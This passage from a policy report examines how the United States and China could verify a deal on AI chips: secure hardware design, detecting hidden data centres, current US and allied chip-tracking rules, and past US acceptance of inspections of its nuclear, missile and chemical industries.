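One safeguard is the open design that flexHEG already calls for. Aarne and Petrie suggest existing open-source security projects, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, as possible starting points. They add that publishing the design may not be enough, because a skilled designer can hide a weakness in it. People have long suspected that the US National Security Agency did this with two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Those cases would give Chinese experts reason to distrust American designers, and American experts would suspect their Chinese colleagues of hiding weaknesses too.

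Aarne and Petrie therefore prefer that rivals work on the design together and justify each choice to one another. This should work best for software and processor logic, which engineers can check mathematically. It is harder for the physical enclosure, because the science of tamper protection is less developed.

A factory could also build something different from the published design. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and photographing their circuits in detail. If a factory had altered *n* devices and inspectors sampled a fraction *p* of all devices, the chance that at least one altered device would be in the sample is

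1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at one in a thousand, the chance is less than 10 per cent for 100 altered devices, 63 per cent for 1,000 and over 99 per cent for 5,000. Sampling is therefore a good defence against an attempt to disable a large part of the American fleet, provided that the tests can identify an altered device. It offers little protection against theft, because a single compromised device may be enough to steal a model.

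#### Two processors that must agree

If the rivals cannot agree on one design, each bloc could make its own security processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would accept a result only if both produced it. A Chinese verifier would not have to trust the American processor, because a false report would be accepted only if the Chinese processor produced it too. American owners would have the same protection against the Chinese processor.

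Using two processors would increase the overhead of security. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rise from 5 to 10 per cent. The processors would also need an enclosure that both sides trusted, to prevent tampering with the part that compares their answers. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

The larger problem is that, in one proposed arrangement, the device locks down when the two processors disagree. This prevents a compromised processor from approving forbidden work, but it also means a deliberately wrong answer from either one can stop the chip. If someone in China could trigger such an answer remotely, the duplicated design would contain the kill switch that American officials fear. A safer version would withhold the signed report but let the chip keep working. The other government would know something was wrong but could not stop the work.

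#### Verification without remote shutdown

The most direct reply is to leave out enforcement and limit the deal to verification. Chip owners could then refuse at any time to supply evidence, and the other side would treat a refusal as a warning and respond by imposing sanctions or leaving the deal.

Updates would still need protection, because new firmware could add a shutdown function later. If every update needed both an American and a Chinese signature, China could not add one alone. But shared control creates a different risk if the firmware expires, say every three months as in the flexHEG proposal. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of the approving states extend the deadline, so that no single state can use a refusal to sign as leverage over the others. With only two approving states, a majority means both. If chips stopped working when their firmware expired, China could disable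 American chips within three months by refusing to sign. A verification-only deal would therefore have to let chips keep running on old firmware.

Giving up shutdown also has a drawback for the United States. A government could report some of its chips missing and secretly send them to a hidden data centre. Because some chips do go missing, the other side could not easily prove the report false. If chips needed regular licence renewals, the parties could disable the missing chips by refusing to renew their licences, but under verification alone those chips would keep working.

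Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which a licence from any one of several major states would keep a chip running, so all of them would have to agree before a chip stopped. This would protect American chips, since Washington could always renew their licences, but it would also let Beijing renew the licences of chips it had hidden.

### Chips that China might hide

American companies publish accounts, answer to courts and employ people who talk to journalists. The Chinese government has more control over what its companies disclose and could help them falsify records. If outsiders could not find hidden data centres, the United States might be the only country to keep rules that both had signed.

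David Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, doubts that China would want to comply. His *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) argues that China and Russia want to overturn the order the United States is trying to preserve, and that these opposing aims "make meaningful arms control impossible". He was writing about arms control in general, but the argument would apply equally to a deal on chips.

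Coe and Vaynman argue instead that if monitoring catches cheating immediately, neither side needs to trust the other, and it does not matter whether one of them wants to change the international order. The monitoring would have to catch even a determined cheat, which for AI chips depends largely on whether the United States could find a data centre that China had not declared.

#### How small a data centre can be

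In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined which safeguards would fail first as dangerous AI came to require less computing. They divided enforcement into stopping violations at monitored sites, keeping new chips out of unmonitored sites, and finding existing undeclared sites. They expect the first two to become more expensive but remain possible as the relevant sites shrink, and they expect the third to fail.

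Satellites recognise data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. At that power it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which few buildings so small have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed all four below that level. Smaller sites look increasingly ordinary, although they also take longer to train a model:

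| H100s at the site | Power | What is visible outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 90 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 25 years |

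The descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The training times assume that each H100 runs at the same speed as in the earlier examples. These times suggest that stricter limits are harder to verify. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run in about a month, but it would be of little use for a run thirty times larger.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for investigators to examine one by one. A site using 0.1 megawatts would be hard to find among millions of mid-sized commercial customers. A larger site might avoid the grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. They note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a state might be able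 to generate the power in secret.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public images and applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a state trying to deceive satellites could disguise larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberate concealment of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, although they consider it difficult at the upper end.

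*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) looked at that upper end and found that hiding 100,000 H100s on the seabed was technically feasible. The main obstacle was maintenance, since large training runs need frequent repairs by hand. A mine would be easier to maintain, and a data centre disguised as an ordinary factory easier still, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention. But a disguised factory might be easier to detect once it was running, since 100,000 chips give off a great deal of heat.

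The problem would shrink over time if the parties could track every new chip, because hidden sites could then hold only chips made before the deal. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking is feasible because TSMC and a few other companies dominate the supply chain. China's own factories are the obvious gap. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, but they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

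#### Estimating the total

An intelligence agency might know that chips were missing without knowing where they were. If China had made or bought a million chips and declared 900,000, the United States could demand an explanation for the other 100,000.

Some people who favour a deal think intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's total number of chips to within 5 per cent. They reason that states will not make a serious effort to hide chips until late, so ordinary sales and production records will exist for most of the chips. Aarne and Petrie add that agencies could watch for researchers who suddenly change their habits, companies that look like fronts, and industrial buildings suitable for conversion.

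The public figures give less reason for confidence. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production by the research firm SemiAnalysis and by Bloomberg differed by 50 per cent. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for worldwide. Intelligence agencies have sources the public lacks, but Baker and colleagues still say it is unclear how effective intelligence work is.

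Even good intelligence can be hard to use. Coe and Vaynman note that a state that reveals its evidence of cheating may become unable to detect it in future, for example because the other side finds the spy. Washington might be sure that China had hidden chips but be unable to prove it to allies whose support it needed for sanctions.

An error of 5 per cent would matter more under some deals than others. In a stock of a million H100s, it would amount to 50,000 chips, enough for five clusters, each large enough to complete the 90-day run. If the deal required China to cut its stock to 100,000, the hidden chips would put it 50 per cent over the limit, at 150,000. If the deal left both countries' stocks at their current size, the hidden chips would add only 5 per cent to China's total. If the deal required only attestation and rough location, the United States would have given up little computing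 power even if China had hidden all 50,000.

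## What Washington and its allies already require of their own chips

Washington is already moving to put governance features on American chips abroad, despite objections from companies and security officials. How much it asks depends on where the chips are, who uses them and who receives the information.

| Chips | Position in early December 2026 | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Sold abroad | A bill close to passing would require checks against smuggling; Nvidia is imposing its own location checks on some customers | Commerce Department and Nvidia |
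| Abroad, rented to Chinese companies | Licence required above the equivalent of about 750 H100s | Commerce Department |
| Inside the United States | Apparently no general federal duty to report chips or computing since January 2025 | California receives some safety reports |
| Anywhere, with results owed to a foreign authority | Nothing owed to China; the EU requires compute figures for the largest models sold there | European Commission |

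### Chips sold abroad

The Chip Security Act would require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip that a company exports, meaning a reliable way to check whether someone has diverted the chip illegally. The final wording was not public on 4 December. The best guide to it is the version that the bill's sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered as an addition to the annual defence bill in June. The mechanisms it lists include:

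- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps continuous control of them, or from another company that Commerce considers reliable;
- location checks that time a signal to a trusted server.

The bill's "attestations" are promises made by companies, not the signed reports from chips that the term has meant so far.

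Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a chip would need only one of these, and Commerce would choose which. The department could also set different requirements for different regions and buyers. It might accept a company statement from Microsoft for a data centre in Malaysia but demand location checks from a local neocloud nearby. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits could give an owner time to move chips before the auditors arrive, whereas nuclear inspectors come at random or at short notice. A treaty partner would have more reason than an official looking for smugglers to insist on surprise visits, because a government can move far more chips than a smuggler can.

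The requirement would begin within a year of the bill becoming law, or around the end of 2027 if the president signs it this winter. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed 180 days and would have required location verification on every covered chip. Lawmakers have extended the deadline and made the requirement more flexible as the bill has moved closer to passing.

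Commerce could keep a record of every exported covered chip, including its location and current user, and could require designers, manufacturers, sellers and distributors to supply the details. This power has drawn less notice, but it would matter a great deal to a deal with China, because a cap on total chip holdings would need a similar record that also covered chips inside the United States.

The register would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that Commerce would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. It also expected companies to have the requested information readily available. But the estimate does not settle the industry's complaint about cost, because the office did not estimate what the security mechanisms would cost. Under the law it applies, conditions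 on an export licence do not count as mandates.

Huizenga's text has three limits that bear on reciprocity. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would restrict a chip to a permitted area, to demand new hardware for location checks, or to apply any of the text's requirements to chips in the United States. These clauses do not prohibit such measures, because the text leaves the department's other export powers intact, but they show what the sponsors thought Congress would accept.

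The text provides for the possibility of Huawei selling chips without tracking. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other export powers had failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips that lacked such checks. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. A deal that put the same checks on Huawei's chips would remove the main ground for a waiver and so make the American rule more secure.

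### The December defence bill

Congressional leaders plan to pass the Chip Security Act together with two other bills, which Faisal summarises. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators softened the servicing rules, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

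Reports differ slightly on how settled the package is. Faisal, relaying Bloomberg, treated Senator Tim Scott's approval as settling the matter and expected the defence bill within days. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), called his approval a significant endorsement of measures that committee lawmakers "want included". Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so anything in the final text will very probably become law. But leaders had not released that text by 4 December, and Nvidia helped get the GAIN AI Act removed from last year's bill.

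Lawmakers from both parties support location checks as a way to keep chips out of China. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who backs all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". A vote for the package is therefore weak evidence that Congress would accept tags on chips that stay in the country, and even weaker evidence that it would let Beijing read them.

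The Chinese government condemned the package in July, when lawmakers moved to put the three measures in the defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The package combines location checks with bans on chips and machines that China wants, so this reaction does not show how Beijing would see location checks alone.

### Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds

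On 30 November 2026, without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to prove the identity and location of their chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. According to Stanciuc, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses the records in its audits.

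So a Malaysian or British company that rents out Nvidia chips will have to accept that a foreign government may learn where the chips are. Under a reciprocal deal, an American company would have to accept the same thing. The two cases differ in how much the two sides distrust each other and in what the company gets in return. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval for chips. An American hyperscaler already has its chips, and seeing Chinese data would mainly benefit the US government.

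The scheme is still small. Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The new requirement will increase the number monitored, but it leaves out American neoclouds, the hyperscalers and foreign companies that own chips for their own use. Nvidia could also drop the requirement, because no law yet obliges it to impose one.

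### Chips abroad rented to Chinese companies

For years, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced American chip could legally rent one in another country. The Commerce Department concluded in January 2009 that export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In November 2026, the department narrowed that exemption considerably.

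The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips, the owner or operator must get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case.

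Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, officials multiply its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. The threshold is therefore

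12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s.

At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would take them more than three years. The rule is therefore strict enough to cover any serious attempt to train a frontier model at one site.

Several sites count as one if their operator has networked them to work as a single system. This partly closes the loophole that lets a developer split a large job into small ones. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. Whether it could train one large model on them would depend on how well training works over slow links.

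The rule makes data-centre operators find out who ultimately owns their customers and how much computing those customers use, which is much of what usage reporting involves, but it does not require any governance feature on a chip. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. An operator that relied on this exemption would presumably need some evidence of what its customer's chips were doing. Washington has in effect started to regulate by type of workload, although it has not said how to verify it.

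The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the shipments are reported. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips must do the reporting, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. An American company's data centre in Johor can therefore receive chips without the licence that a Malaysian company's data centre there would need, as long as the shipments are reported.

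The details could still change. BIS put the rule into force before consulting the public and will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence. Nvidia has asked Congress to write the rule into law, and the AI OVERWATCH Act's provision on remote access might do so.

### Chips inside the United States

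Neither the Chip Security Act nor the remote-access rule covers much activity inside the United States. The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, and it certainly does not cover an American company that trains its own model there.

Washington did once ask American companies about their computing at home. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for the sake of national defence. The order told Commerce to collect reports on:

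- models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA;
- computing clusters at a single site with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second.

Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model weights and how the models performed in safety tests. Cluster owners had to report the location and total computing power of each cluster. The threshold for clusters is equivalent to 100,000 H100s, at 10^15 operations per second each. A cluster of that size running at 40 per cent of its peak would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days.

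In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel the first reports from developers. That September, Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

This short history supports both sides of the argument. A president was able to require declarations of large clusters and training runs without waiting for Congress. Such declarations are the basic American obligation in the proposals from Baker and colleagues and others. The thresholds were far higher than those proposals need, since Baker and colleagues would start at thousands of chips, but a later order could lower them. But the next president cancelled the requirement by signing an order, and Chinese negotiators would know that a new one could end the same way.

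No general federal duty to report domestic chips or training runs appears to have replaced it. California and New York have gone further, though mainly on safety. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of them must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act. Both laws use the amount of computing to determine which developers they cover, but neither requires developers to report where their chips are or how much work each cluster does.

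Some members of Congress want to require much more. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model give the Energy Department their code, training data and model weights on request, and bar them from releasing the model until they complied. That would reveal far more to the American government than any chip-based report described so far. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would also pause advanced AI development. Neither bill has become law. To enforce a pause, officials would need to know which companies were training large models and where, so such a law would probably bring back domestic reporting, with stronger requirements than those in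 the 2023 order.

### What Washington has promised Beijing

None of this information goes to China. Trump and Xi's September 2026 summit and their November promise to keep humans in charge of military AI decisions created no known duty to report or to admit inspectors. Biden and Xi made a similar statement in November 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and it also came without verification.

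Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's proposed incident alert system would come closer to a duty owed to a foreign state, since each government would have to tell the other when something had gone wrong, though each would still decide what to disclose. The two governments have also planned a dialogue on AI, which would be the natural place to discuss how each could check the other's chips, but neither appears to have publicly proposed discussing verification there.

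The Treasury, which has talked to Beijing about AI incidents, also helped write the latest restriction on Chinese access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the remote-access rule. Its title follows a presidential order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use. The Treasury's role in both efforts could make it easier to trade one for the other, but there is no public sign that anyone has tried.

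### What allies already accept

Data centres in allied and partner countries are used to US oversight. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign data centres apply for trusted status, subject to a review against "detailed and verifiable criteria". The Chip Security Act would require them to accept audits, company statements or location checks. The remote-access rule also puts pressure on their governments, because Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export system.

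Washington can impose these conditions without a treaty because allied buyers want American chips. An export licence could not deliver everything a reciprocal deal would require. Commerce could probably make a German data centre run software that sends a chip's location to a joint US-China body, as a condition of buying the chip. But only Germany could give Chinese inspectors the right to enter the building, and it would also have to decide whether its privacy law allowed the data to leave. Huizenga's text already requires Commerce to work out how its rules would apply in countries with data privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders.

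The European Union has gone further than Washington in requiring AI developers to disclose the computing they use. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or once the developer knows that it will. The developer must also document the computing and energy used in training and give this record to the Commission's AI Office on request. These duties began to apply in August 2025 and cover any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model.

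American developers therefore already owe information about their computing to a foreign authority. A Chinese developer that sold a model of that size in Europe would owe it too. This is the closest existing rule to a matching obligation on both countries' companies, and a third party receives the information. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also imposes safety duties on models above a compute threshold.

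The European system has gaps as a model for a deal with China. Developers report their own figures, with no signed evidence from the chips. The AI Act exempts military uses and generally does not apply to a model that a company never releases or uses in Europe. Washington also did not negotiate the arrangement. American companies comply because they want European customers, and they have far less reason to fear that Brussels will pass their training schedules to a rival military than they would with Beijing.

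A deal would also need companies in allied countries to take part. TSMC and Samsung would have to supply production records if the parties wanted a complete register of new chips. The remote-access rule already tightens the checks that such manufacturers, and the companies that package their chips, must make on chip designers in countries that need a licence. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, does not direct Commerce to impose its security requirements on companies that manufacture chips but do not design them. European and Asian chip designers would have to add the same features as Nvidia, or buyers who disliked the features could buy from them instead. Neoclouds such as Nebius in the Netherlands and Nscale in Britain would have to report on the same terms as American ones.

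The MATCH Act suggests how Washington might seek that consent. It gives partners 150 days to align their controls and threatens to restrict their companies' sales and servicing if they don't. Such pressure may secure Dutch or Japanese co-operation against China, but it would be a poor way to set up an agreement with China, because allied governments would have to admit inspectors and defend that decision to their voters. No allied government seems to have said publicly whether it would accept such terms.

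### How much of the step remains

Existing rules do more to prepare for location verification than for other governance features. If the Chip Security Act passes, Commerce will have legal authority to check exported chips and keep a register of them, and companies will have several years of experience with both before any deal with China is likely. The remaining technical work would be to make the checks reliable even when a government tries to evade them, and to let someone other than Nvidia run the verification servers.

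Requiring usage reports would be a bigger step beyond existing rules. The remote-access rule requires operators to measure how much computing they rent to Chinese companies, and the AI Act requires developers to record how much they use in training. The 2023 order would have let Washington see the largest American clusters, but it is no longer in force. No American or allied rule described here caps how much computing a company may use for its own models.

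The hardest part is giving Beijing information that would otherwise go only to the Commerce Department. Huizenga's text applies the confidentiality section of the existing export law to the information Commerce collects. That section generally keeps licence information from the public unless the commerce secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest. Congress wrote it to protect exporters, and nobody seems to have tested whether a secretary could use the national-interest exception to give Beijing the locations of an American company's chips. A treaty or a new statute would be a safer legal basis, but either would need votes from legislators who have so far supported tracking to keep chips away from China.

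These rules might make a reciprocal deal harder. China's internet regulator cited calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia over the H20. Once tracking is law, Chinese officials will have more reason to see it as a tool of American export control, and American companies will have grown used to being exempt from the strictest requirements. Washington could reduce both effects by first applying location checks to some of its own domestic data centres and sharing the results only with American officials. That would cost little and reveal nothing to Beijing, but the Chip Security Act's sponsors chose to leave chips in the United States out of their bill.

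## When Washington has accepted inspection of its own industry

Other governments have asked the United States to open its own industry to the kind of inspection it wanted abroad. The United States agreed to inspections of its civil nuclear plants, missile factories and chemical plants, but refused inspections of its biological laboratories.

| Case | What other states wanted | American industry | What Washington could withhold | Approval | What inspectors could do |
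|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear plants, offer of 1967 | The same burden on American companies as on their own | Little sign of protest | Anything of direct national-security significance | Senate, unanimously, in 1980 | Audit and visit a few plants |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Access to match what Washington wanted | Security agencies objected more than contractors | The inside of the monitored factory | Senate, in 1988 | Watch one factory gate and visit 31 listed sites |
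| Chemical weapons, 1997 | The same rules for every member | Main trade association in favour | Samples, and sites where a visit might threaten security | Senate, 74 to 26 | Visit declared plants and, on challenge, other sites |
| Biological weapons, 2001 | Declarations and regular visits | Government feared for companies' trade secrets | Some details, but too few for Washington | Rejected before any Senate vote | Nothing, because the talks collapsed |

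### Civil nuclear plants

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency audits their nuclear material and sends inspectors to check that none of it has gone into weapons. The treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States, to accept these safeguards.

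Japan and several West European countries objected to this difference while diplomats were drafting the treaty. According to the State Department's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, they feared that inspections would disrupt their plants and expose trade secrets, while their American competitors would avoid both. A history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, ACDA (2025), also describes French concern that inspectors from Eastern Europe would commit industrial espionage. Washington could not point to a matching Soviet concession, because Moscow refused safeguards on its own territory.

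President Johnson answered the allies in a speech on 2 December 1967, saying that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves" (Hibbs, 2013, *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*). He offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national-security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, welcomed Johnson's announcement as a step towards equal controls, according to a declassified State Department history (2018). The two offers helped bring the main industrial countries into the treaty.

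Johnson's promise took 13 years to become a binding agreement. Inspecting every eligible plant in the United States and Britain would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. Australia therefore proposed full inspections only for plants that had advanced designs or mattered most to international competition. When the agreement took effect in December 1980, Washington gave the agency a list of more than 200 facilities. The agency chose two reactors and one fuel factory for full inspection, and later two more fuel factories for lighter checks. The State Department's account mentions no protest from the American companies concerned.

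Washington could remove from the list any facility that took on national-security work, and Congress could block additions. Still, inspectors sometimes got close to valuable technology. Between 1983 and 1985, they could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls of a new uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio.

The inspections later became largely symbolic. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) found that every inspection since 1993 had taken place at Washington's request, to document how it handled surplus weapons material. Hibbs says there were few inspections mainly because of cost, as checking one more plant in a country that already has nuclear weapons usually adds little or nothing.

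Washington repeated the approach with the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of safeguards. The IAEA approved the model text in 1997, after learning that Iraq had run part of a secret weapons programme near sites that IAEA inspectors were visiting. The United States accepted the full text but added a national-security exclusion. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, told the committee that Washington could use the exclusion "unilaterally and without explanation". Where Washington let inspectors in, officials could cover equipment, close doors and turn off computers.

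The committee approved the protocol by 19 votes to 0, and the full Senate consented in 2004. Senators still wanted the president to certify that officials would assess the security risks at sensitive sites. They also understood that the IAEA would not check whether the American declaration was complete, since everyone knew it would leave out the weapons programme.

The American obligation was of almost no use for finding hidden activity. But Susan Burk, a State Department official, said that inspections in the United States had the "political purpose" of showing support for the wider system, according to Arms Control Today. Brooks believed that fewer countries would have accepted the protocol if Washington had refused it. By March 2004, 81 states had signed their own versions.

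### Missile factories

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Unlike the nuclear safeguards, the treaty brought Soviet officials to an American company's factory.

Washington had proposed on-site inspections to Moscow for more than 30 years, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history (Harahan, 2019). In 1987 American negotiators wanted the right to enter factories and missile sites at 24 hours' notice. When Moscow seemed likely to agree, the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the proposal because Soviet inspectors would gain the same right, Time reported. A Pentagon official said that the idea of Soviet inspectors inside a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

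Washington softened its demands. The administration said it no longer needed such strict checks because Moscow had agreed to give up all the missiles, but the agencies' alarm was plainly another reason. The same could happen with AI chips. If Washington demanded short-notice access to Huawei's data centres, Beijing could agree and ask for equal access to Google's.

In the end, each side could station up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one of the other's factories, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not go inside. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a Soviet city then closed to foreigners. The Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until 1987.

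The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* shows that the two posts were less equal than they looked. Votkinsk was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors could therefore weigh, measure and scan departing rail cars, and look inside eight missile canisters a year. Soviet inspectors at Magna could stop, measure and weigh large vehicles, but the plant shipped no permitted missile that resembled a banned one. Washington had offered Magna "for reasons of reciprocity". It accepted a foreign presence at a private company's gate but probably revealed little about its current weapons.

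Other inspections went further, allowing Soviet teams to visit 31 missile sites in the United States and five allied countries, and American teams to visit 130 on the Soviet side. The Pentagon set up a new agency to run the American inspections and escort Soviet visitors. Early estimates put its staff at up to 400 and its annual budget at more than $120 million. The FBI director chose one of the new agency's deputy directors, who was responsible for counterintelligence.

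The terms on the missiles themselves also favoured Washington. The National Security Archive (2019) describes how Moscow stopped tying the deal to missile defence and long-range weapons, then agreed to destroy its new SS-23 missiles. Reagan could therefore present the inspections as something the United States accepted in return for a good deal. A president would find it harder to make that case for a cap on computing, because it would restrict the United States, which has the lead.

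The treaty remained in force for about 18 years after the inspectors left the factory gates. In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw, citing Russian violations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), Washington gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August. Inspectors at Votkinsk could not have ruled out a banned missile from another factory, just as inspectors at a declared data centre could not rule out a hidden data centre elsewhere.

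### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients also have ordinary industrial uses, so companies must declare plants that handle certain chemicals and let international inspectors visit them. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection, even at an undeclared site.

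The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American lobbying group, supported ratification. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, opponents of the treaty called it a burden on business and hinted that the association wanted to sell more chemicals to countries such as Iran. A simpler commercial reason is that the treaty required members to stop trading some of the listed chemicals with non-members three years after it took effect. It would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the Senate approved it, so American companies could have lost foreign customers if the United States had stayed out.

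The Senate consented on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed. To win that vote, supporters accepted more conditions than the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had recommended in the previous Congress, when its *Senate Executive Report 104-33* proposed seven conditions and 11 declarations. The final resolution had 28 conditions that supporters and opponents had agreed on, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. The Senate dropped five more that would have prevented the president from completing ratification.

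Some of the conditions limited what inspectors could do:

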